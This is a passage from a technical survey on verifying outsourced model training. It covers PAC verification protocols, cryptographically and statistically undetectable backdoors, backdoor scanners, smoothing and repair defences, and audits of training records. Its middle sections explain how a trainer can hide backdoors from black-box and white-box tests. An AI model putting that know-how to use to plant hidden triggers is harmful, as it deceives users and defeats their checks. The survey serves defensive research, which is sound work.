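For a single cut-off, checking the certificate takes the user as many examples as learning the cut-off. Checking takes fewer examples than learning when there are $d$ groups of applicants with a cut-off for each. The trainer then sends the $d$ cut-offs and, for each group $i$, two scores $a_i\le b_i$ and a number $\ell_i$. He claims that a share $\ell_i$ of all applicants are in group $i$, score below $a_i$ and would repay, and that an equal share are in group $i$, score at least $b_i$ and would default. If he is right, every model in the class has a loss of at least $\tilde\ell=\ell_1+\dots+\ell_d$.

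The user measures the loss of the delivered model and rejects it if her estimate is clearly above $2\tilde\ell$. She then sorts her examples into $2d+1$ bins, two for each group and one for everyone else, and tests whether the claimed shares are right. A trainer who claims too little fails the check on the loss, and one who claims too much fails the check on the bins. If the model passes both, then, except with a small probability, we have

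$$L(h)\le 2\tilde\ell+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad L(\mathcal{H})\ge\tilde\ell-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}$$

and together these give the guarantee above.

She saves examples in the test on the bins. Estimating every share separately would take on the order of $d$ examples, but testing whether a complete list of shares is correct takes only about $\sqrt d$, because she can count the pairs of examples that fall in the same bin. Suppose a trainer claims that 10,000 bins are equally likely, when half of them are empty and the other half are equally likely. Among 1,000 examples there are about 500,000 pairs. If the claim were true, about 50 pairs would share a bin, but she will find about 100. She can reject the claim even though more than 90 per cent of the bins contain none of her examples.

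The user needs on the order of $\sqrt d\,\log d/\varepsilon^6$ examples. Learning a model to the same factor-of-two guarantee without help takes at least about $d/\log d$ examples, as does estimating the lowest loss, so the factor of two does not explain the saving.

The high power of $\varepsilon$ is a serious weakness, however. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and constants ignored, verifying takes the user fewer examples than learning only when there are more than about 60 billion groups. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues believe that $\varepsilon^6$ can be improved to $\varepsilon^2$, which would save the user examples on problems of ordinary size. The honest trainer also has to collect on the order of $d^3$ examples, far more than he needs for learning, and would presumably charge for them.

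### Sending a description of the data

Later protocols removed the factor of two. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2023) covers a broader class of models, which output "yes" on up to $d$ separate intervals of a line and "no" elsewhere. A bank might use such a model to flag several ranges of loan amounts for review.

In their protocol, the trainer sends a simplified description of the data. He divides the line into about $d/\varepsilon$ pieces, each containing a share $\varepsilon/d$ of the inputs, and treats each piece as a single point. This loses little because $d$ intervals have at most $2d$ ends. A model therefore treats all the inputs in a piece alike, except in at most $2d$ pieces. Those pieces together contain at most about $2\varepsilon$ of the inputs, and using finer pieces reduces that share. The user checks the description with the kind of test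 she used on the bins. Once she trusts it, she can compute the best set of intervals from it without further examples. She needs on the order of $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ examples, and her model's loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, so she could answer the question about the 80 per cent.

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, show that this approach is general. *Distribution testing* asks whether examples come from a distribution that someone has described. The standard version demands that the description be right in every respect, which takes far too many examples when inputs have many features. Bun and colleagues ask only that no rule in a limited class $\mathcal{F}$ can expose a difference. They measure the difference between distributions $P$ and $Q$ by

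$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\big|\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\big|$$

which is the largest gap, over all rules in the class, between how often a rule says "yes" under $P$ and under $Q$.

For PAC verification, the relevant rules have the form "model $f$ gets this example wrong". If the trainer's description passes a test against all these rules, every model in the class has nearly the same loss on the description as on the real data, so the user can check that the delivered model is near the best using the description alone. Any method for this kind of testing therefore yields a verification protocol in which the user needs about as many examples as the test does. Bun and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that a verification protocol yields a test for whether labels are purely random. They call the relation between testing and verification a "mild equivalence".

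For intervals, this reduces the number of examples the user needs to $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$. With $d=10{,}000$, that is a hundredth of what learning requires, if the hidden constants are similar. They also obtain the first saving for rules made of $d$ separate rectangles, or boxes in more dimensions, but this saving is so far only theoretical. In two dimensions the number of examples grows as $d^{6/7}\log^2 d$, which, with natural logarithms, stays above $d$ until $d$ exceeds about $10^{24}$. Their protocols also assume that the honest trainer knows the data distribution exactly. They suspect, but do not prove, that a trainer with a reasonable number of examples would be enough in the cases they treat.

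The table leaves out constants and the dependence on $\delta$.

| Class | Protocol | Loss guaranteed | Examples the user needs | Examples for learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ groups, one cut-off each | Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues | $2L(\mathcal{H})+\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt d\,\log d/\varepsilon^6$ | $d/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Up to $d$ intervals | Mutreja and Shafer | $L(\mathcal{H})+\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ | $d/\varepsilon^2$ |
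| Up to $d$ intervals | Bun and colleagues | $L(\mathcal{H})+\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$ | $d/\varepsilon^2$ |

### Limits on the saving

No protocol can improve on the last row by more than a constant factor. Mutreja and Shafer prove that for every class of VC dimension $d$, the user needs at least on the order of $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$ examples. The proof uses $d$ inputs that the class can label in any way. If their labels are fair coin flips, no model has loss below one half, so an honest trainer must be able to convince the user that a model with that loss is near the best. If each input's label is slightly biased one way or the other, better models exist, and the user must not accept that claim. She therefore has to distinguish the two cases, and an earlier result in distribution testing gives the number of examples this requires. Before this proof, it was conceivable that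 some classes needed only about $\log d$ examples.

The bound applies to protocols that must work for every distribution. Bun and colleagues prove a related bound for protocols in which an honest trainer must succeed only when the inputs follow one particular distribution, but soundness must hold for every distribution. Roughly, if models in the class can fit random labels noticeably well on $m$ examples from that distribution, the user needs at least about $\sqrt m$ examples to verify.

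For some classes of models, the trainer hardly reduces the number of examples the user needs. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues construct such a class on a set of $2d^2$ inputs, where every model answers 0 on exactly half of the inputs and 1 on the rest. Suppose the correct answer is always 1. The best model is the one whose zeros fall on the rarest inputs, so the user has to know which inputs are rare. With far fewer than $d$ examples, she will probably see no input twice, and her data will look the same whichever half is rare. She needs on the order of $d$ examples, and learning a model without the trainer takes only a logarithmic factor more.

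The example is somewhat artificial because it requires her to end up with a model from the class. The rule "always answer 1" is outside the class but has zero loss, and she could check it with a few examples.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) proves that a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class of yes-or-no functions if the honest trainer has unlimited computing power. This does not contradict the $\sqrt d$ lower bound, which relies on random labels, because Gur and colleagues assume that the input determines the label. Their assumption is reasonable for road signs but not for loans, where two people with identical applications may behave differently. They regard the result as a sign that the theoretical model becomes trivial unless the honest trainer's work must also be feasible.

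### Letting the trainer look up the labels

A trainer can also help when he has better access to data than the user, for example if he can obtain the label of any input he chooses while the user has only random examples. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues give a protocol for this situation when the models are weighted sums of a few *parities*, where a parity indicates whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Small decision trees can be written this way. An efficient method can learn such models if it can choose the inputs, but under a widely held assumption, no efficient method can learn them from random examples alone.

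The user runs that method and sends her questions to the trainer. She mixes in inputs whose labels she already knows, disguised so that he can't pick them out. If he lies often enough to affect the result, each round has a small chance of exposing him, and she runs enough rounds to make detection very likely. Once she knows which parities matter, she estimates their weights from her own examples. Because she builds the final model herself, the trainer has less influence over it than if he delivered it complete.

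Gur and colleagues greatly reduced the number of examples she needs. In the original protocol, that number grows with the number of input bits $n$, but in theirs it depends only on how many parities she wants and how accurately. They also treat functions that depend on only $k$ of the $n$ bits, for which she needs on the order of $2^k$ examples. If a decision depends on five yes-or-no fields, she needs a constant multiple of 32 examples, whether the form has 50 fields or 5,000.

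They also have a protocol for a class of shallow logic circuits, but its guarantee is looser, because the loss may exceed the lowest possible by a factor that grows with a power of $\log n$. All of these protocols require every combination of input bits to be equally likely, which is far from true of real loan applications.

### Known algorithms and downloaded models

In practice, few users know the lowest loss in a class or expect to reach it. They want a model about as good as a standard training method would produce, which is close to what this subject calls the honest model. Mutreja and Shafer adapt the definition to this aim by replacing $L(\mathcal{H})$ with the average loss of a named algorithm $A$:

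$$L(h)\le\mathbb{E}\big[L(h_A)\big]+\varepsilon$$

Here $h_A$ is the model the algorithm returns, which varies from run to run. The average over runs is used because the user has too few examples to run the algorithm and can't know how well any particular run did.

All the protocols so far assume a trainer who answers one user's messages or prepares evidence about her data. Someone who publishes a free model is unlikely to do that for everyone who downloads it. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) proposes that the trainer publish a single certificate that any user can check against her own data. The paper considers algorithms that use data only through averages, each computed to within a tolerance $\tau$. Gradient descent is one example, since each step uses the average gradient.

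The certificate lists the answers to all $k$ of the algorithm's questions. Running the algorithm takes on the order of $\sqrt k/\tau^2$ examples, because each question depends on earlier answers, which creates the same danger of overfitting as when a trainer sees exact scores. A user who has the list knows every question before she looks at her data, so she can check all the answers with about $\log k/\tau^2$ examples. For a million questions, $\sqrt k$ is 1,000 and $\log k$ is about 14. If her data differ from the trainer's in a way that matters to the algorithm, she rejects, so any result she accepts is valid for her data as well as his.

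The certificate lets the user get by with less data, but she still has to retrace the algorithm, which takes about as much computation as running it. It is therefore of little use to someone who outsourced training for lack of computing power. The certificate can also be very long. Training a network with a billion parameters for 10,000 steps involves $10^{13}$ averages, which take up about nine terabytes at a tolerance of 0.01.

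The user also can't expect checking averages to be a general shortcut if she wants the best model in a class. Ngo and Kim show that she can check $k$ averages with about $\log k$ examples, but Mutreja and Shafer show that she needs at least about $\sqrt d$ examples for this goal. So if the trainer knows which averages she takes, $k$ must be at least about $2^{\sqrt d}$, which is around $10^{30}$ for $d=10{,}000$.

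### Rare triggers and large networks

Loss is an average, so PAC verification can miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, just as a validation set can. Suppose a trainer adds a backdoor to the best model in the class, the resulting model is still in the class, and at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs carry the trigger. Soundness then doesn't require the user to reject the backdoored model. Making $\varepsilon$ smaller doesn't help the user if the trigger never occurs in ordinary data.

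A simple class of models restricts which backdoors are possible. For example, no set of credit-score cut-offs can respond to the last digits of the amount requested. The trainer could still make the bank refuse everyone in a small group by raising that group's cut-off, but the bank could notice this by reading its 100 cut-offs. A class of large neural networks offers neither protection, because it generally contains backdoored versions of its good models and nobody can read their parameters the way the bank can read its cut-offs.

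The theory is also far from covering such networks. The known protocols are for cut-offs, intervals, boxes, sums of parities and shallow circuits. For a class with a VC dimension of a million, which is modest for neural networks, the lower bound at $\varepsilon=0.01$ is on the order of ten million examples. That may be too pessimistic, because it covers the worst possible distribution, and networks often learn from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests. Even then, the user would still need a protocol that works for the network she ordered.

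## Whether any test of the delivered model can rule out a backdoor

Validation accuracy and PAC verification both measure how often a model is right on ordinary inputs, so they can miss a backdoor that ordinary inputs never activate. A user can look for a backdoor by sending the delivered model unusual inputs or examining its parameters. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some models can have backdoors that no practical test of either kind will find.

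### A backdoor as two algorithms

Their definition starts from the agreed training procedure, *Train*, which takes labelled examples and returns an honest model $h$ that answers 1 or −1 (approve or refuse, say). A dishonest trainer has two algorithms of his own. He runs *Backdoor* instead of Train, and it returns a model $\tilde h$ together with a secret key $bk$. The other algorithm, *Activate*, uses the key to alter an input $x$:

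$$x'=\text{Activate}(x;bk),\qquad \|x-x'\|\le\gamma,\qquad \tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x)$$

The altered input must lie within a distance $\gamma$ of the original, and the model must give it the opposite answer. In the loan example, Snoogle runs Backdoor once, before delivery, and runs Activate for each applicant who pays.

The definition compares the model's answers to $x$ and $x'$, so the honest model is not needed to say what the backdoor does. It is needed only to say whether the backdoor is hidden. A test is an algorithm $A$ that examines a model and outputs 1 if it finds the model suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

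$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big|\le\text{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the security parameter, which sets the size of the underlying cryptographic problem. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $\lambda$, and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/\lambda^c$ for every constant $c$. The probabilities are taken over the randomness in both training and the test. The first probability is the test's false-alarm rate and the second is its detection rate, so a backdoor is undetectable if the two rates are practically equal for every efficient test.

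Goldwasser and colleagues compare the range of models that Train might produce with the range that Backdoor might produce. Two honest runs of Train belong to the same range, however much their parameters differ. This avoids a problem with the definition in *BadNets*, which relies on a single honest model and can therefore count another honest model as backdoored.

Undetectability therefore describes the trainer's procedure, not any particular model. Honest and backdoored training could in principle produce the same parameters, and the only difference would then be that somebody holds a backdoor key. The definition also requires an agreed training procedure, which a user who hired the trainer for its expertise may not have.

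### Querying the model and reading it

The strength of an undetectability guarantee depends on what information the test has access to. A black-box test sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs, while a white-box test uses the complete description of the model, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker test that uses only averages over the data, such as the expected loss. A user who relies on an acceptance threshold is estimating such an average.

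They prove that a model trained by any procedure can have a backdoor that no efficient black-box test detects. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

The proof relies on digital signatures. The backdoored model differs from the honest one only on inputs that contain a valid signature, which nobody can produce without the secret key. A tester without the key will therefore see only the honest model's answers, except with negligible probability. Even if she reads the parameters, she cannot find an input on which the two models differ. But she might notice that the network contains a signature check, so the theorem does not cover white-box tests.

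The theorem also requires inputs longer than a signature, which is at least a few hundred bits in common schemes. A photograph has room for one. The last few digits of a loan amount are too short, so the loan example illustrates the danger but does not meet the theorem's requirement.

The white-box theorem is stronger but covers far fewer models. Its main case is random Fourier features, a method in which the network has one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training sets only the output weights. The theorem assumes that at least one of two lattice problems is hard even for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and one of the problems is to estimate the distance between its closest points. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem.

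In this attack, the trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data, but his random weights contain a pattern that only the key reveals. Any efficient test that could distinguish them from truly random weights would also solve the lattice problem. The user can therefore inspect every weight and all the training data without learning anything about the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. That proof instead assumes that a hidden cluster in a random graph is hard to find.

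The trigger can be very small. Naturally occurring adversarial examples typically require a change of about $\sqrt d$ to an input with $d$ coordinates. With the backdoor, a change of about $d^{\varepsilon}$ is enough, for any $\varepsilon>0$ the trainer chooses. For $d=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the natural change is 100 and the backdoor change is about 2.5, ignoring constants.

The two backdoors also differ in whether someone who sees triggered inputs can learn to make new ones. Seeing many of them isn't enough to copy the signature backdoor. With random Fourier features, the trainer triggers the backdoor by adding the same secret change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can use the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor can be undetectable to white-box tests and also resist copying.

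### Why a higher threshold does not help

Checking whether a model's accuracy reaches $a^*$ is itself an efficient black-box test. If the backdoor is undetectable to such tests, then for every threshold

$$\big|\Pr[\mathcal{A}(h,D_{valid})\ge a^*]-\Pr[\mathcal{A}(\tilde h,D_{valid})\ge a^*]\big|\le\text{negl}(\lambda)$$

If the bank raises its threshold from 92 to 95 per cent, it will reject more models, but honest and backdoored ones equally often. The rejection rates will also be equal if it adds validation examples, sets a threshold for each class or tests the model with stickers of its own design. If the bank thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the trainer planted such a backdoor, it should still think so whatever the result of these tests.

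This result concerns the best attack, and many real attacks are weaker. For instance, most of the backdoored traffic-sign networks in *BadNets* would have failed a strict accuracy threshold.

The same reasoning applies to certificates of robustness, which are meant to guarantee that no small change to an input alters the answer. Suppose a training procedure always produced perfectly robust models, and a trainer had an undetectable backdoor for it. Every input to the backdoored model could have a nearby input with the opposite answer, yet the model would almost always pass any efficient test that the robust models pass.

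### Tests with unlimited computation

Someone with unlimited computing power could break the cryptography and find these backdoors. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe backdoors that stay hidden even then. They use *total variation distance*, which is the largest gap that any test, efficient or not, can achieve between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. For a network whose first layer turns $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers, they show that the distance between honest and backdoored models is at most of order

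$$\sqrt{m/n}$$

up to logarithmic factors. If the distance is 0.01 and an honest model would pass the user's checks 95 per cent of the time, a backdoored one passes at least 94 per cent of the time.

The bound is nearly tight, because a simple test, summing the squares of the first layer's weights, comes close to it. If the weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the sum averages $mn$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2mn}$. In a backdoored layer, the average is lower by about $m$, or $\sqrt{m/2n}$ standard deviations, which is hard to notice when $m$ is much smaller than $n$.

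The backdoor does something different from the earlier ones. Instead of changing the model's answer, it makes the model give almost the same output for two inputs whose outputs should be much further apart. In a system that matches images, this could produce a false match. Bogdanov and colleagues define the backdoor's strength as

$$\frac{\text{smallest output distance an efficient outsider can find}}{\text{largest output distance with the backdoor}}$$

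If the strength is above one, the trainer can produce closer matches than anyone without the key. This strength provably grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$, divided by $\sqrt{nm}$ and by a factor for how much the later layers distort distances. This part of the theorem does depend on cryptographic assumptions, because an outsider with unlimited computing power could search for equally good matches. She still could not reliably tell whether the trainer had planted a backdoor.

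They also point out that the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features has a strength below one. Without the key, an outsider can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the backdoor supplies. The theorem still holds, since it concerns only whether the backdoor is hidden. But the same search must also work on honestly trained models, because otherwise it would distinguish them from backdoored ones. A user of this method is therefore vulnerable to adversarial examples even if her trainer is honest.

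### How close these models are to ordinary ones

The 2026 theorem places three constraints on the model. Its inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, as in most digital images. The first layer must have random, normally distributed weights that training does not change, and it must output fewer numbers than it receives. The remaining layers must roughly preserve distances, so that a change in their input never produces a much larger or smaller change in their output.

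Most networks in use violate the last two constraints. Ordinary training adjusts every layer, including the first. A layer that reduces the number of values cannot preserve distances, which rules out the usual final layer of a classifier with ten classes. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated their backdoor on a network trained to turn small greyscale pictures of clothing into lists of numbers that describe them, instead of on a classifier. A simple classifier applied to those lists was right about 89 per cent of the time, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models, so the constraints allow useful learning.

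The demonstration doesn't show that the backdoor was well hidden. The network's first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which makes $\sqrt{m/n}$ about 0.57. If the user thought an honest and a backdoored network equally likely, the sum of squares alone would let her guess right about 58 per cent of the time. The paper leaves the exact distance for this network to future work. To bring $\sqrt{m/n}$ down to 0.01, the first layer would have to shrink its input by a factor of 10,000, which would reduce the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph to 15 numbers.

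In separate experiments on single layers with 100 inputs, the backdoor produced matches 200 to 400 million times closer than the best that three other algorithms found. The theorem's guarantee does not cover backdoors this strong, and a test with unlimited computing power could detect them. The researchers think it plausible that no efficient test could, but they have not proved it. The trainer cannot strengthen the backdoor without limit, because a standard lattice algorithm recovered sufficiently strong backdoors in layers with up to 50 inputs.

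Other researchers have extended the theory towards ordinary models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Kalavasis and colleagues covers some neural networks and language models, but even its honest models must contain deliberately scrambled programs. Bogdanov and colleagues also cite two 2026 papers, in which Choudhary and colleagues prove that efficient tests cannot detect certain backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers, and Eggen and colleagues report experiments where a backdoor in modern classifiers survived several defences. A user who inspects the parameters of an ordinary network therefore still has some chance of finding a backdoor, but a trainer may be able to hide more than the existing theorems show.

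### Inspection in practice

Practical methods look for traces that known kinds of backdoor leave. Fine-Pruning, by Liu and colleagues, targets neurons that stay nearly inactive on ordinary inputs, because backdoors often use them. The user runs a small set of clean examples through the network, removes the neurons that respond least, and briefly retrains the rest. She doesn't have to decide first whether the network has a backdoor. The method assumes that the backdoor and the intended task use largely separate neurons, or that retraining will disrupt whatever they share.

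Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign almost any clean image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the user has reason to suspect a backdoor. The method assumes that a single small patch works on most images and that the trainer targeted only one or a few classes. No class would stand out in the *BadNets* attack that shifted every digit's label up by one. There is also no common patch for the method to find when the trigger differs from input to input, as in the signature backdoor.

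Both methods require access to the parameters, so a customer who can reach her model only through the provider's servers cannot use them. A trainer who controls the whole procedure and knows which method the user will apply can defeat some of these checks. Other methods look for unusual statistical patterns that poisoned training examples leave inside a network. Goldwasser and colleagues show that these methods cannot detect their white-box backdoors without also solving the hard problems that underlie them.

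A scanner's value depends on its error rates and on how common backdoors are. Suppose one downloadable model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of honest models. Only about one flagged model in 56 has a backdoor. Among models that pass, about one in 9,500 has a backdoor, down from one in 1,000 before the scan, so the scan is useful. If all the backdoors were undetectable, the scanner would flag only 5 per cent of the backdoored models, and the share among models that pass would still be one in 1,000.

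### Averaging over noisy inputs

A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method called smoothing, for models that return a score between −1 and 1. The user adds random noise $z$ of typical size $\sigma$ to the input, repeats this several times, and averages the model's scores:

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[h(x+z)\big]$$

If two inputs are much closer together than $\sigma$, their averages cover nearly the same set of points, so $g$ gives them nearly the same score, whatever the trainer did to $h$. The user can estimate the average with a small number of queries. If the correct score and the distribution of inputs vary smoothly, $g$ is about as accurate as $h$, apart from an error that grows with $\sigma$. She can check the accuracy of $g$ on her validation set.

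The user has to know roughly how large the trigger is to disable it with noise. Adding noise of about 500 dollars to the requested loan amount disables a trigger in the last two digits, but not one that changes the amount by 5,000 dollars. If the bank adds noise of 5,000 dollars, the model can barely distinguish a loan of 10,000 dollars from one of 15,000. A trainer who knows the noise level can plan for a larger trigger.

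Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out a different weakness of smoothing. They imagine a tax authority that buys a model to screen tax returns for fraud. The supplier might sell tax evaders a small change to the way they write their address that gets their returns past the model, and smoothing could help against that. But the supplier might also keep a secret list of people whose returns the model should always flag. He can make the model flag all similar returns too, so that averaging over noisy inputs still gives the wrong result. These returns are such a small share of the total that the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

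### Rebuilding the answer from other inputs

Their own defence queries the model only on inputs outside the neighbourhood of the suspect input. It then uses a known pattern in the correct answers to infer the correct answer for the suspect input.

Suppose house prices are close to a linear function of a house's features, and the trainer has corrupted the model's answers for houses similar to $x^*$. The user picks a random line through $x^*$ and two other points on it, chosen so that each point alone is distributed like an ordinary input. The trainer can corrupt only a small share of ordinary inputs without noticeably reducing accuracy, so the model's answers at both points are probably good. She extrapolates linearly from these two answers to estimate the price at $x^*$, repeats the procedure with other lines, and takes the median of the estimates.

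To define security, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have the user choose a distribution of clean models without looking at the delivered one, for example the models that honest training would have produced. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the largest loss she allows the delivered model $\tilde f$, and $\varepsilon_1$ the largest she allows the repaired model $g$. Whenever $L(\tilde f)\le\varepsilon_0$, the defence must ensure that

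$$L(g)\le\varepsilon_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad g\approx g^{ideal}$$

where $g^{ideal}$ is a draw from the clean distribution. In the strongest version, the total variation distance between the two is negligible, so the trainer's choices have practically no effect on the result. In weaker versions, the two models' predictions may differ by a small amount.

The user can check the condition on $\tilde f$ with on the order of $1/\varepsilon_0^2$ labelled examples, so an acceptance threshold is useful again. The threshold can't reveal a backdoor, but it can establish that the trainer has corrupted too few ordinary inputs to defeat the repair. She has to trust only that the correct answers follow the assumed pattern.

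For linear patterns, the repair itself needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries it makes doesn't depend on the number of features, $n$. Learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of $n$ examples. The repair's main drawback is lost accuracy, because extending the line magnifies errors by a factor of about $20n$. With 50 features, guaranteeing a price to within 1,000 dollars requires a delivered model that is within one dollar on most houses. The trainer can still choose where the answer falls within that range. If the noise in the true prices is harmless, an improved method removes this bias on average and magnifies errors somewhat less.

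Another version repairs the whole model at once. It applies when the inputs are bits and the correct answer is close to a combination of a few parities, as in small decision trees. The correct answer determines which parities matter, so the user finds the same ones in any sufficiently accurate model, whatever backdoor it contains. She then estimates their weights from her own examples, much as in the PAC verification protocol for parities.

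These guarantees also require the inputs to follow a known distribution, such as one in which every combination of bits, or every point in a region, is equally likely. Real houses and tax returns are not distributed like that. People also tend to pay for a large neural network because no simple pattern fits their problem. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real models.

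### Checking one input at a time

A user might also accept that she can't tell whether a model has a backdoor, and only try to recognise when an input activates it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game. The attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$. Chance then picks a trigger $x^*$ from the distribution, and the attacker chooses a backdoored model $f^*$ from the same class such that

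$$\Pr[f^*(x)\neq f(x)]\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

With equal probability, the defender receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which. She may read the model's parameters.

The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who could pick it before choosing $f$ could start with a model that already had an exception at that input, and then remove it. The defender could not tell which of the two models was the original.

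The table compares this approach with the two kinds of repair.

| | Smoothing | Rebuilding the answer | Checking one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input under attack | Trainer, within a known distance of an ordinary input | Trainer | Chance |
| What has to be simple | The correct answers vary smoothly | The correct answers follow a known pattern | The class of models |
| Access to the model | Queries | Queries | Parameters and queries |
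| What the user gets | An averaged score | A replacement answer or model | A warning about one input |

Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{F}$, and $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ means a quantity proportional to $d\varepsilon$. She can therefore detect the trigger reliably only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

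She trains new models on small sets of examples labelled by the model she was given. Each set has about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples, few enough that it probably contains no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. The new models then vote on the suspect input, and she rejects it if most of them disagree with the given model. Her chance of error is provably at most about $15d\varepsilon$. For $d=1{,}000$ and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, the bound is about 1.5 per cent.

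Retraining on a small sample catches rare backdoors more easily than common ones, the opposite of testing on a validation set. A model that departs from a simple rule on very few inputs is unusual for its class, and retraining tends to produce a more typical one. However, the theorem covers only triggers that are themselves ordinary inputs, such as one particular applicant's form, and not a sticker that never appears in the user's data.

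The voting method can take exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that efficient detection is possible for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For some classes, such as decision trees when every combination of input bits is equally likely, detection is much easier than learning. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and a path with $k$ questions applies to one input in $2^k$, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long path. In a tree with 1,000 end points, fewer than 0.1 per cent of random inputs follow a path of 20 or more questions. If the backdoor changes less than one answer in a trillion, its trigger will almost always follow such a path in the backdoored tree, so the user can reject every input that does.

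Christiano and colleagues prove that, for the class of all logic circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defender can detect a backdoor noticeably better than by guessing, even when she can read the whole circuit and is given the trigger. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be obfuscated, which means rewritten so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. Large neural networks can imitate any circuit in this class, so the result extends to them as a class.

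In this proof, though, the original model is also an obfuscated program. A user who ordered ordinary training could reject an obfuscated network if she could recognise it as one. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether backdoors can be detected efficiently in shallow circuits, which are thought to be impossible to learn efficiently.

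## Checking the training process instead of the result

A user who cannot rule out a backdoor by examining the delivered model can check whether it is the model that her own training procedure produces, rather than how well it scores. If it is, she does not need to guess what a trigger might look like, because a trainer who inserts a backdoor nearly always has to depart from the agreed training at some point.

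Such a departure can be obvious in the training steps even if it hardly affects the score. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an image network for 10,000 steps and altered 100 of those steps for each of ten images they wanted it to misclassify. All ten attacks succeeded, and the network's accuracy was 93.06 per cent, compared with 93.14 per cent after honest training. No usable acceptance threshold separates those two scores. In a similar test on a language model, their check of individual steps let through only alterations of about a millionth of full strength, which changed none of the targeted answers.

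### What the user has to fix in advance

Checking the training process requires a complete description of it. In the scheme by Su and colleagues, the user publishes the starting parameters, the training data and their order, the loss function, the batch size, the learning rate at each step, the random seeds, the numerical precision and the stopping rule. The trainer makes any choice she leaves out, and may be able to exploit it. For example, Jia and colleagues mention an attack that creates a backdoor just by reordering clean training examples.

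She also needs a record that the trainer cannot change later. At regular intervals during training, he saves the model's parameters and anything else needed to continue from that point. He sends her a hash of each saved state, which commits him to it. She chooses which parts of the record to check only after she has the hashes.

The first state in the training record must be the agreed starting point, the last must be the delivered model, and each must follow from the one before by the agreed computation. A dishonest trainer can commit to false states, but if the delivered model did not come from that computation, at least one step in the record will be inconsistent with it. The user could find the inconsistency by recomputing every step, but she would be repeating the entire training. Practical methods reduce this work or give it to someone else.

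### Giving the same work to several trainers

Jia and colleagues have the user hire several trainers and compare the models they return. She divides the training into stretches of $k$ steps and gives the whole job to one main trainer, who returns the parameters after each stretch. For $m$ stretches she chooses, she also sends the starting parameters and the instructions to $n-1$ other trainers. She then has $n$ models for each of these stretches, which should be nearly alike.

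Next she measures the distance between each pair of models by masking random parts of some reference images and comparing how the models' answers change. Honest models differ only by chance, so they form a tight cluster, while a backdoored model is usually far from them and from models with other backdoors. The user has to know the minimum number of honest trainers. She finds the tightest cluster of the corresponding size and uses a statistical test to decide whether the main trainer's model fits it.

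In the main experiment, eight of 16 trainers were malicious and each used a different backdoor. Over 15 runs with varying settings, the method classified 239 of 240 trainers correctly. Jia and colleagues describe this as identifying 99.6 per cent of the malicious trainers, but their detailed results show that it caught all of them. The one error was an honest trainer classified as malicious. This is about the expected number of errors, since there were 120 honest trainers across the runs and the test should misclassify roughly one in 100 of them.

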